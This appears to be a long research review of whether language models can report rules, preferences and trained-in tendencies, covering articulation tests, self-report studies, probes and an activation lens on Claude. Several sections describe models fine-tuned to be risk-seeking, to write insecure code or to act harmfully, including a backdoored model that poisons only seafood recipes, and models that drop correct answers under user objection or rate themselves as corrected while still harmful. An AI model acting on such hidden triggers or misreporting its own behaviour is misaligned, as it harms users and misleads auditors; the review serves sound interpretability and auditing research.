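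Researchers should score a model's stated rule against both the rule that generated the examples and the model's behaviour. Suppose the intended rule is "contains the word 'lizard'", but the model states that "lizard" must be among the first three words. The two rules disagree about strings that have "lizard" only in fourth or fifth place, so researchers could test the model on 100 of those. If it labels 90 of them "False", its statement describes its behaviour better than the intended rule does. If it labels 90 of them "True", it follows the intended rule but has failed to state it.

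GPT-3 might have used a rule other than the intended one, so Sherburn and colleagues accepted any statement that described the model's labels across a wide range of strings. They read hundreds of statements and found no alternative rule that fit those labels. The wrong statements also conflicted with the labelled strings in the prompt. GPT-3 was therefore probably not accurately describing some other rule.

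However, the intended rules only approximately described what GPT-3 had learned. To see how it would handle an unfamiliar alteration, the researchers repeated the second round of fine-tuning without strings in which a word had formatting marks, such as asterisks, around it. When they tested GPT-3 on such strings, it exceeded 90% accuracy on only 3 of the 10 rules. A complete description of its behaviour would have to include these exceptions, which neither the model nor the researchers had stated.

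The same problem affects the unnamed cities. Brussels is about 260 km from Paris, which is less than GPT-3.5's average error. If a model identified City 50337 as Brussels, and its predicted distances fitted Brussels better than Paris, its answer would correctly describe what it had learned. The 56% success rate may therefore understate how often the models' answers matched their predictions.

### Passing a concept from one model to another

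Another way to score a statement is to use it as an instruction and see what results. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,270 concepts from fields such as humour, fiction, journalism and peer review.

A sender model gets a prompt describing a concept, such as a joke that ends with a surprise, and labels a set of jokes "yes" or "no". A receiver model gets about 30 of the jokes with their labels, but not the prompt, and writes a prompt that could have produced those labels. The sender then labels new jokes twice, once with the original prompt and once with the receiver's. If the two sets of labels match, the receiver has stated a rule that works like the original, even if the wording is different.

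The researchers measure the match by mutual information, which is how much one set of labels tells us about the other, in bits:

*I* = Σ *P*(*a*, *b*) log₂ [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))]

Here *a* is the label from the original prompt, *b* is the label from the receiver's prompt, and the sum covers the four combinations of "yes" and "no". If each prompt produces "yes" half the time and the labels agree on 80% of jokes, *I* is about 0.28 bits, out of a maximum of 1. Exactly reversed labels would also give 1 bit, so the researchers report accuracy too.

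Rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark, served as a positive control. Shuffling the labels gave a baseline score for when there was no rule to recover.

Spangher and colleagues ran the test on 14 open models with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters, using an algorithm to find the best prompts. As the models became more capable, 321 concepts reached roughly the level of the checkable rules, and 884 were still improving with the strongest models. The other 65 levelled off below the checkable rules, and none reached that level even with GPT-5.6. These 65 often concerned the identity or social group of a text's author or audience, such as a community's in-jokes. The boundaries between these three groups of concepts are uncertain. When the researchers resampled their data, 163 of the 1,270 concepts had less than a 60% chance of staying in the same group.

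Spangher and colleagues don't conclude that the models use these 65 concepts but can't state them, partly because examples didn't help. A few examples might convey a concept that a sender had but couldn't describe, so the researchers added four labelled examples to the prompts for 449 concepts that seemed hard to convey. In the two models that gained, the average improvement was only 0.006 bits. One of these models improved by more than the noise on 42 concepts and the other on 43, but only four concepts were on both lists, about as many as chance alone would produce (42 × 43/449 ≈ 4).

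Spangher and colleagues also found that models labelled texts for the 65 concepts as consistently as for the others, but that the largest models agreed with each other least on these concepts. We would expect this if each model applied a stable criterion of its own and none had the concept that people use. They suggest that the knowledge may not exist in these models. But their evidence is negative, and examples in a prompt are only one way to bring out what a model knows.

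People seem to share many of these concepts. The researchers found earlier studies of human agreement on 37 of the 65, and agreement was moderate or high for 28 of those 37. The limit therefore applies to the models, not to language in general.

High scores on this test also need careful interpretation, because the researchers didn't use human labels. If a sender treated "ends with a surprise" as "longer than average", the receiver could easily recover its labels, and the sender would seem to have conveyed the concept perfectly. A high score shows only that the sender followed some rule that the receiver could state. Because the receiver works out that rule from the sender's labels, the test doesn't show whether the sender could report its own rule.

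### Preferences that written criteria miss

Researchers can use records of what people chose to check whether a model has learned something about human judgement. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected such records for 42 tasks, including which academic papers reviewers accepted and which stories readers upvoted.

The study compared three ways of predicting these choices. The first used only features that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. The second added criteria written in words, which a language model applied to each text. The third was a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the texts and their scores on the criteria. If the third predicts better than the second, the fine-tuned model must be using something the criteria don't cover.

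The measure is AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen one that people didn't prefer. Guessing gives 0.5. For stories on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, the written criteria scored 0.665 and the fine-tuned model scored 0.792. The criteria's improvement over guessing was about 57% of the fine-tuned model's, or (0.665 − 0.5)/(0.792 − 0.5).

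More criteria would probably not have closed this gap. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimated that adding more would never raise it above about 0.668. But some of the fine-tuned model's advantage came from clues unrelated to quality, such as the time of a post. As the researchers corrected for more of these clues, the model's AUC fell towards an estimated limit of 0.73. At that limit, the gap would be smaller but still substantial, with the criteria capturing about 72% of the predictable preference.

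Spangher and colleagues estimate that, across whole fields, criteria capture at least 85% in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61–85% in humour, fiction and peer review. The gap tended to be wider when more people took part in each judgement. This fits the sociologist Harry Collins's idea that groups share some norms they can't fully put into words. But the researchers say they have not shown that the gap is tacit knowledge. They have only ruled out some other explanations, such as weak models applying the criteria.

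The fine-tuned model may also benefit from having read many texts of the same kind. It may be able to tell when a story is unusual, whereas a model applying a criterion reads one story at a time. Two people who examined texts with large gaps did mention novelty, along with clear writing and plot twists, but they often found it hard to describe these qualities further.

The gap also doesn't show that the fine-tuned model can't state what it uses, because other language models wrote the criteria. To test this, researchers could have the fine-tuned model label stories as the sender and ask a receiver to infer its rule from the labels. They could also ask the fine-tuned model to state its rule without the labels in its prompt. If its statement predicted its labels well on new stories, the model could state information that the original criteria had missed. If only the receiver's statement predicted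 them well, the rule could be expressed in language, but the model using it had failed to state it.

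## Whether models can report how they were trained to behave

Developers want to know whether a model takes risks, writes unsafe code or gives in under pressure. Training can create such a tendency through examples that never describe it. If the model could still describe the tendency, an auditor could ask about it instead of testing the model in thousands of situations.

### Models that describe a new tendency

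In January 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. The models were never described as risk-seeking in the examples, but they described themselves that way when asked. Models that had learned to write code with security flaws could also report that they did so. In a third task, models learned to steer a conversation so that the other person said a secret word, and they could often identify the word afterwards.

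Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the three tasks with open models of 9 to 32 billion parameters. The models described the tendency correctly every time for risk, 82% of the time for insecure code, and about 70% of the time for the secret words.

Some questions give better evidence than others that a model can report how it was trained to behave. "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" is itself a choice between a risky option and a safe one, so a model might answer "risk" just because it has learned to pick risky options. This explanation works less well for "Do you write secure or insecure code?", because answering that question doesn't involve writing code.

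Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for reports that a single word couldn't express. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices made by 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, was choosing between flats that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, and always chose the option with the higher score

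*S* = Σ *wᵢxᵢ*

where *wᵢ* is the weight of an attribute and *xᵢ* is its value on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −60 for size and 30 for ceiling height, and the flats are otherwise the same. A flat with values of 0.8 and 0.5 scores −33, and one with values of 0.3 and 0.2 scores −12, so he takes the smaller flat. The models saw 50 choices for each character but never saw the weights.

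Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and worked out the weights they were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report those weights. The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without fine-tuning, the models' reports correlated with the same weights at 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge of what buyers like can't explain the result. Training the models to report the weights of half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation found in people is about 0.80.

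However, these weights belonged to characters that the models were imitating. A model may have learned a fact about Macbeth much as GPT-3.5 learned that City 50337 was Paris. One check would be to ask the model how Macbeth chooses flats without asking it to imagine being him. If its answers were just as accurate, that accuracy would be weak evidence that the model can report on itself.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether a model's reports about itself change when its behaviour changes back. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure code. This made the models harmful in many unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then tried to reverse the effect by fine-tuning the models on correct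 answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' worst replies were and had the models rate themselves, for example as good or evil.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the harmfulness of the trivia models averaged 0.71 after the wrong answers and 0.43 after the correct ones. Their self-ratings fell much further, from 0.62 to 0.14. The largest model's harmfulness had dropped to 0.18, so the two smaller models must still have averaged about 0.55. Their self-ratings averaged at most 0.21. An auditor relying on those self-ratings would have thought the correction had worked.

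Across all 15 models, harmfulness and self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79. But the trivia models could produce this pattern without self-knowledge. A model trained to answer questions wrongly may also answer wrongly when asked if it is good or evil. The usual answer is "good", so it says "evil", and it goes back to "good" once it has learned to answer correctly again. The models trained on insecure code are better evidence because they were not trained to give wrong answers, but their self-ratings rose only to 0.36.

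### Models that follow a rule without reporting it

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. The model wrote recipes, a program replaced each banned ingredient with a substitute, and Agarwal fine-tuned the model on the results without mentioning a ban. When asked what it would put in 100 new dishes, the model left out all five ingredients 90% of the time, up from 4% before training. When asked what a traditional chef would use that it would avoid, it named an average of 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48.

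The original model had no ban to report, so its score of 0.48 can't measure knowledge of one, and a comparison with that score can't show a loss of self-knowledge. Agarwal also trained a version with rewards for leaving the ingredients out of its own dishes and including them when describing a chef's. That version learned to include them almost everywhere. It obeyed the ban in only about 3% of dishes but had the highest reporting score, 0.76. The score therefore seems to depend largely on how readily a model writes the names of the ingredients. Most dishes also can't earn a perfect score of 5, because few traditional recipes use all five ingredients.

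Agarwal argues that the scores were low because training suppressed the names of the banned ingredients. A model that avoids writing "butter" will have trouble writing "I avoid butter". When asked what a professional chef would use, the fine-tuned model mentioned at least one banned ingredient in 36% of dishes, down from 93% before fine-tuning. Adding 20 examples in which the model listed its banned ingredients did not raise its score.

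Agarwal argues that the model could still access the information. When asked which ingredients it would personally use, the model gave answers that matched its recipes 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for guesses based on how often it avoided each ingredient overall. But listing ingredients is very similar to writing a recipe, so the model may have done the same task twice. A test that meets the sensitivity criterion would let the model report the ban without writing the suppressed words, for instance by answering yes or no for each ingredient.

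In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied tendencies that nobody had deliberately trained into the models. They ran nine existing tests on models from six laboratories, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. One test measures, for each academic subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They asked each model to estimate its own rates and calculated the correlation between the estimates and the measured rates.

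The average correlation between the models' estimates of their own rates and their actual rates was 0.04 when they saw only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. With the same questions in view, their estimates for capable AI agents in general did just as well (0.28). The other models' behaviour predicted a model's rates much better (0.53), so the rates were at least partly predictable.

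The average of other models' answers about themselves also predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24). Averaging probably explains part of this advantage, because it removes some of the random error in individual answers. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. These fitted the model's own behaviour at 0.27 and other models' behaviour at 0.25, so they contained almost nothing specific to the model giving them.

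Models' reports about their own behaviour also become much less reliable when the behaviour depends on a narrow trigger, according to earlier work that Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) cite in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. In one of their own examples, a model adds a poisonous ingredient to recipes, but only when the dish is fish or seafood. They suggest that such a model answers a general question by repeating standard claims about being helpful and harmless, which it learned in its training as an assistant. Those claims are also true of most of its recipes.

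*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) sets a harder test, in which the model has to name its trigger when the prompt doesn't contain it. The score uses the best of several guesses, so researchers need to compare it with the score of a model without a trigger that makes the same number of guesses.

### Three explanations of an accurate report

A model that reports its behaviour accurately may be retrieving a stored fact about itself, inferring the answer from what AI assistants usually do, or monitoring how it makes decisions. When its reports are likely to fail depends on which explanation is correct.

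Inference is the easiest to test, because another model with the same general knowledge should do equally well. The reports of random weights in Plunkett and colleagues' study pass this test, because models without fine-tuning could not guess the weights. For characters that had not appeared in the fine-tuning examples, GPT-4o's reports correlated with the weights it used at 0.46, and at 0.71 after training in self-report. But its choices and reports for these characters both came from GPT-4o's existing assumptions about them, such as Jean Valjean's taste in cereal. Another model with similar assumptions might have reported the weights just as well.

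In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its own replies, such as the second character, without writing the replies out. They then trained GPT-4o on the same examples of Llama's behavior. On new tasks, Llama's predictions about itself were correct 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were correct 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own replies better than Llama predicted GPT-4o's. Training GPT-4o on more examples barely improved its predictions about Llama, so Llama probably had information about itself that the examples didn't supply. But Llama had no such advantage in predicting whether it would give in to objections, where it scored 74.5% and GPT-4o scored 76.5%.

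Researchers can test whether a model predicts its own behaviour from a stored fact by changing the behaviour without training the model to predict the change. If it relies on a stored fact, its predictions should still match the old behaviour. Binder and colleagues did this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on another model's replies. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, which is evidence against the model relying on a stored list of old replies. The test is less useful for a simple tendency like risk-taking, because the training that changes the behaviour may also update the stored fact.

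Bozoukov and colleagues' experiments suggest how that could happen. They fine-tuned some models with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that researchers train while the original weights stay fixed. The smallest kind, a rank-1 adapter, takes the activations *x* entering one layer and adds

Δ = *α*(*a·x*)*b*

to the layer's output, where *a* and *b* are learned vectors and *α* is a constant. The input affects how strongly the adapter pushes, but the push is always along the same line, *b*. One such adapter was enough for models to describe their risk-taking correctly every time and their insecure code 85% of the time. Adding a single fixed vector to the activations, whatever the input, worked about as well.

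The same vector may therefore make a model choose gambles and also describe itself as risk-seeking, without the model examining its choices. The report would then be accurate because it and the behaviour have the same cause. Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher, instead takes a similar result as a sign that such reports come at least partly from an introspective mechanism (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026). Researchers could test whether the report depends on the model monitoring its choices by leaving the vector in place and using a second intervention to make the choices cautious again. If the model still described itself as risk-seeking, the report would not depend on such monitoring.

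Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the vectors for risk and insecure code were nearly unrelated. The vector for insecure code led to accurate reports about risk only about 10% of the time. If these reports came from the model's general ability to monitor itself, we might expect the vectors to have more in common. A separate association for each tendency seems a better explanation.

Monitoring is the hardest explanation to establish. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that it requires two things. The report must depend on internal states that nobody could work out from the input alone, which they call privileged access. It must also come from a part of the model's processing that represents those states, which they call second-order computation. Llama's success at predicting itself is evidence of privileged access, but Llama may have begun to compute its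 reply internally and then read off the second character. Binder and colleagues suggested this themselves, and it would explain why their models could not predict features of long replies, such as the main character of a story.

Singh and colleagues re-examined a study in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input did at least as well as the models on one version of the task. In another version, Singh and colleagues randomly reassigned the labels so that these no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, and the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label. The models could have succeeded in the original study by classifying the sentences, without any access to their activations.

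Experiments that plant something in a model's activations provide the strongest evidence for monitoring. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) added vectors for concepts such as "bread" to the activations of Gemma 3 27B and other open models, then asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. With several wordings of the question, the models sometimes detected one, and they never claimed to when no vector had been added. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it claimed to detect a thought in 42% of the trials without an added vector.

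In another model whose training stages were available, the ability appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Fine-tuning on good replies alone did not produce it. Refusal training may hide the ability by teaching models to deny having thoughts. Removing the direction associated with refusing from Gemma's activations raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

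Singh and colleagues tested what models detect in such experiments by adding a "gaslight" condition. They used a prompt to push four open models towards a concept, without altering the activations directly. The models often reported an injected thought anyway, so they may only notice that something is unusual. Even a model that reliably detected injected thoughts might be unable to observe how it weighs two gambles.

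Models can also fail to detect ordinary changes to themselves. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models can detect their own quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Showing them text they had written did not consistently help, though the text may have contained few clues.

### Why some models succeed and others fail

Larger models sometimes report more accurately, as in Vaugrante and colleagues' study. But size can't explain most of the differences between these results. A model with 9 billion parameters described its appetite for risk correctly every time, while Agarwal's model, with 8 billion, failed to list its banned ingredients. Blandfort and Pawar found that the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for frontier models than for smaller ones. The 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a moderate improvement is still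 possible.

Whether a model can report a tendency probably depends largely on the kind of tendency. Fine-tuning on risky choices shifts a model's behaviour in one direction that already has a common name, so a single stored association is enough for an accurate report. No such association covers how often a model gives in to objections about law compared with chemistry. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a model can compute one reply while it processes a prompt, but no single run contains the rate of a behaviour across many conversations. They also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their reports partly described how they used to behave.

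The wording of a question can also keep a model from reporting what it has learned. Developers train models not to sound harmful, which may make their reports about harmful behaviour less accurate than their reports about a preference for large flats. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' estimates of harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower when the question was about themselves than when it was about AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B's estimate of how often it would give in to objections was zero in every subject. Asking models instead which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour raised the average correlation between their answers and their actual behaviour from 0.04 to 0.22.

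Even a well-worded question can change the behaviour it asks about. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that on three of four tasks, models behaved differently after filling in a general personality questionnaire earlier in the same session. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate conversations.

The scores also measure different things. Suppose a model gives in to objections 20% of the time in law, 30% in history and 40% in chemistry. If it estimates 30% for every subject, it is right on average, but Blandfort and Pawar's method gives it a score of 0 because the estimates don't distinguish the subjects. If it estimates 70%, 80% and 90%, the correlation is 1, although every estimate is 50 points too high.

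Vaugrante and colleagues trained some models to be harmful and others not to be, so the models they compared differed greatly. A rough sense of being "more harmful than usual" would produce a high correlation across such models, but would not help any of them predict where it will cause harm. A model might therefore report accurately that training made it risk-seeking, yet be unable to predict which gambles it would take most often. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a model on risky choices and asking it about both.

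## Evidence from inside the network

When a model fails a question, its answers alone can't show whether the information is missing from the network or only from what it writes. Researchers who have the model's weights can look for the information in its activations. If they find it, they still have to test whether the model uses it, because activations contain a lot of information that doesn't affect the output.

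### What a probe can and can't show

To tell beginners from masters, a simple probe takes the chess network's activations at one layer, a vector *x* for each position, and turns them into a probability that the players are beginners:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*w·x* + *b*))

Training adjusts the vector *w* and the number *b* until *p* is close to 1 for beginners' positions and close to 0 for masters' positions. The network's own weights don't change.

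A high score may reflect what the probe has learned and not what the network represents. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. If a probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, its selectivity would be only five points, and the 97% would be weak evidence about ELMo. They found that some popular probes, especially those with a hidden layer between input and output, had low selectivity, and that simple linear probes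 were more selective.

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Suppose the next step in the chess network depends on the activations *x* only through *u·x*, where *u* is a fixed vector. Moving *x* by *c* along the probe's direction *w* changes *u·x* by *c*(*u·w*), which is zero when *u* and *w* are at right angles. The probe could then identify beginners perfectly from a direction that has no effect on the predicted move. Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested whether the language model BERT uses the information probes find in it. They removed the directions that carried a property, such as part of speech, and measured how much BERT's word predictions changed. How well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the predictions depended on it.

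A failed probe isn't conclusive either, because the information may be at another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

### Labels that probes read better than models state

An assistant that can use tools, such as a search engine or a calendar, has to work out what a request requires. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) labeled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing, such as arithmetic or a comparison, and whether it asks for something to be changed, such as a booking. They trained a linear probe for each label on the model's activations just before it began to reply.

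For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got all three labels right on 94% of 920 test requests. When the researchers explained the labels to the model, showed it four worked examples and asked it to classify the same requests, it got all three right on 68%. For three other models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the gap between the probes' accuracy and the model's own was 25 to 38 percentage points.

Most of Llama's gap comes from one label, whether a request needs outside information. Its answers were only 79% accurate on that label, compared with 98% on whether the request asks for a change and 89% on processing. The probes scored 97% or more on each. Errors compound when all three labels must be right. The product of Llama's three accuracies, 0.98 × 0.89 × 0.79, is about 0.69, close to its actual score.

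The comparison also favours the probes because they learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while Llama's prompt contained four. The labels follow conventions that examples help to teach. For instance, a question about a footballer's current club counts as needing outside information, even though a model may remember a club. Choo and colleagues also trained classifiers on only the text of the same 1,600 requests, without Llama's activations. These classifiers got all three labels right on 83–86% of the test requests, at least 15 points better than Llama's own answers, so the labelled examples probably explain much of the gap between the probes and Llama's answers.

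Llama's activations seem to contain information that the text classifiers miss. The probes beat the best text classifier by 8 points on the main test. The gap was larger on 220 requests with misleading wording, where the probes got all three labels right 60% of the time, compared with 36–39% for the text classifiers. One of these requests says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need to look up live data, but the answer is in the request.

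A fairer verbal test would be to fine-tune the models to state the labels, using the same 1,600 examples. Even if the models still did worse than the probes, that wouldn't show that they use knowledge they can't state, because Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models rely on this information when they choose a tool.

### Correct answers that a model almost never gives

Zorik Gekhman and colleagues (2025) compared internal and external measures of factual knowledge in three open models. For each question, they collected correct and incorrect answers, and paired every correct one with every incorrect one. Their measure of knowledge is

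*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score) / (all pairs)

Two correct phrasings and three wrong answers make six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. A scoring method that ranks the correct answer higher in five of them gives *K* = 5/6.

The external scores came from the model's output, such as the probability it gives to an answer. The internal score came from a probe trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On average, *K* was 40% higher, in relative terms, with the internal score. For some questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

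This probe was also trained on labelled examples, but they helped it less than in Choo and colleagues' study. The test questions were about other facts, so the probe could learn from the labels what activations look like when an answer is correct, but not which answer is correct. It could still have learned general clues, such as that well-known names are more often right. Some perfect rankings also occur by chance. If a question has one correct answer and four different wrong ones, random scoring ranks the correct one first a fifth of the time.

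With 0 successes in 1,000 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate goes up to about 0.4%, so a model that "never produced" the answer may still produce it very rarely. It may also recognise the answer more easily than it can recall it, as people often do. These results suggest that a model can contain information that has little effect on its answers. The chess network is different because its information about beginners does affect its moves.

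### A lens for what a model is ready to say

A probe is trained to detect whatever its labels define. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, instead looked for representations that a model could put into words.

At each token, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix, *W*, to get a score for each token that could come next. Let *h*(*ℓ*, *t*) be the residual stream at layer *ℓ* and token *t*. A small change to it affects the final layer at that token and at every later token *t′*. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects: it specifies how much each number in the final vector changes for a small change in each number of the earlier one.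 The Jacobian lens uses the average

*J_ℓ* = E[∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*)]

where E means the average over 1,000 texts, all tokens *t* and all later tokens *t′*, including *t* itself. To read an activation *h*, the researchers calculate

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*J_ℓ h*))

Here norm rescales the vector as the model does, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The result is a ranked list of the tokens that this activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

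An activation may make a word more likely in a single text for reasons specific to that text. Averaging over many texts leaves its general tendency to make the word more likely. The lens can therefore rank "spider" highly for an activation even when the model is not about to write "spider".

Each token has a lens vector, a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to a row of *WJ_ℓ*. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built by adding a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25, each multiplied by a non-negative number. Without this limit, sums of lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation, because there are more tokens than dimensions.

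The researchers can also overwrite what the lens reads. To replace "spider" with "ant", they put the two lens vectors into a matrix *V*, calculate how much of each is present (*c* = *V⁺h*, where *V⁺* is the pseudoinverse of *V*), exchange the two amounts to get *c′*, and set

*h′* = *h* + *V*(*c′* − *c*)

The swap leaves everything in *h* at right angles to the two vectors unchanged. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

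### Line breaks and languages

Documents often have lines of roughly equal length, and a model continuing one in the same format has to track that length. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 11 such passages, and in nearly every one it broke its lines at about the right column. In one passage, whose lines were about 46 characters long, the lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt while Claude was continuing the text. When the researchers replaced every lens count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties, Claude still broke the line in the same place.

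They then asked how long the lines were. Claude answered 46, and number words appeared in the lens at 20 positions. The same replacement changed the answer to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, Claude answered "F", for "forty", and the replacement changed this to "S". Numbers appeared at even more positions this time, although Claude never wrote one.

Claude therefore uses the length of a line without first putting it in a form it can report, and does that when a question requires it. An observer who read the lens only while Claude was continuing the text would have missed this knowledge. The same happened with grammar. When Claude predicted the next word of a passage, it correctly supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked which part of speech would come next.

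Swapping the lens counts did not move the line break, but we would expect that if the counts are close to zero, because swapping them would change almost nothing. Claude could place the break correctly with those counts absent, which is better evidence.

A second experiment avoids this weakness, because the relevant word was in the lens during every task. Claude read eight passages, including one in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations for the question. Claude then answered French when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still noticed a French sentence the researchers had inserted into the Spanish text.

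The same replacement changed what Claude reported about the language but didn't affect its use of the language. This shows that continuing the text doesn't depend on the word "Spanish" that the lens finds at the question. But the researchers altered only the question's tokens, so Claude might still rely on similar information at the tokens of the Spanish passage.

### A small part of the representation controls the report

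Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much of a concept's representation lies in the J-space. They recorded Claude's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about" a given concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into a J-space part, which 16 lens vectors could reproduce, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's squared length.

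To see which part of the vector matters for reporting a concept, the researchers asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They replaced the chosen concept with another from the same category in one part of the vector at a time, with changes of equal size. The new concept reached Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they changed the J-space part, and in 5% when they changed the remainder. The smaller effect disappeared when they prevented the remainder from changing the J-space in later layers.

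We should expect some of this difference, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's words. A test with an unspoken intermediate step is more informative. The researchers built probes for such steps in 90 prompts, such as a probe for China in a question that describes the country without naming it. Only about 10–15% of each probe's variance lay in the J-space. Swapping that part for another concept's changed Claude's answer to match the other concept in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-space values fixed, the rate fell to 6%.

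A probe built from average activations mostly picks up the large remainder, which may identify the concept reliably but has little influence on the answer. If researchers changed the activations along that remainder and the answer stayed the same, they might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

The researchers also removed the ten most active lens vectors at each token, across a band of layers. Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text and find answers in a passage, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The full results for recalling facts are more mixed, although Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. Claude's score on multiple-choice questions barely changed, but its score on trivia questions with open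 answers fell well below that of a smaller, intact model. Without these vectors, Claude seems to keep much of its ability to recognise a correct answer but lose much of its ability to supply one.

### How far to trust the lens

Each lens vector stands for a single token, and many concepts have no token of their own. For example, "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two separate words that a reader has to put together. A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts relate. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens gives mostly noise, which could mean that the model has nothing reportable there or that the lens can't read it.

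Some of the replacements also failed. When the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in prompts about its properties, the answer changed to match in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. Replacing numbers worked least often. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them inside it in a way that doesn't match the lens vectors for number words. If it does the latter, the lens could miss a count that is in the J-space, which makes the line-wrapping result less certain.

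Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, and outsiders can't repeat them without the weights. But Anthropic invited outside comment, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long accept that some representations are more available for report and reasoning than others. They are less sure that the more available ones form one connected system, since each could become available through its own mechanism. The study of unstated knowledge requires only that some information is available for report and some isn't.

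The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and the neurologist Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired the research. According to this theory, many specialised brain processes work without awareness, and people become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that all those processes can use. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they find many parallels between this workspace and the J-space. They single out the line-length result as a case in which the same information passes from automatic use to deliberate access on demand. But they also note that the human workspace holds perhaps three or four items, whereas the J-space seems to hold about 25 tokens (though far fewer separate ideas). Another difference they note is that the human workspace sustains its items through loops of activity, which a transformer lacks within a single pass through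 its layers.

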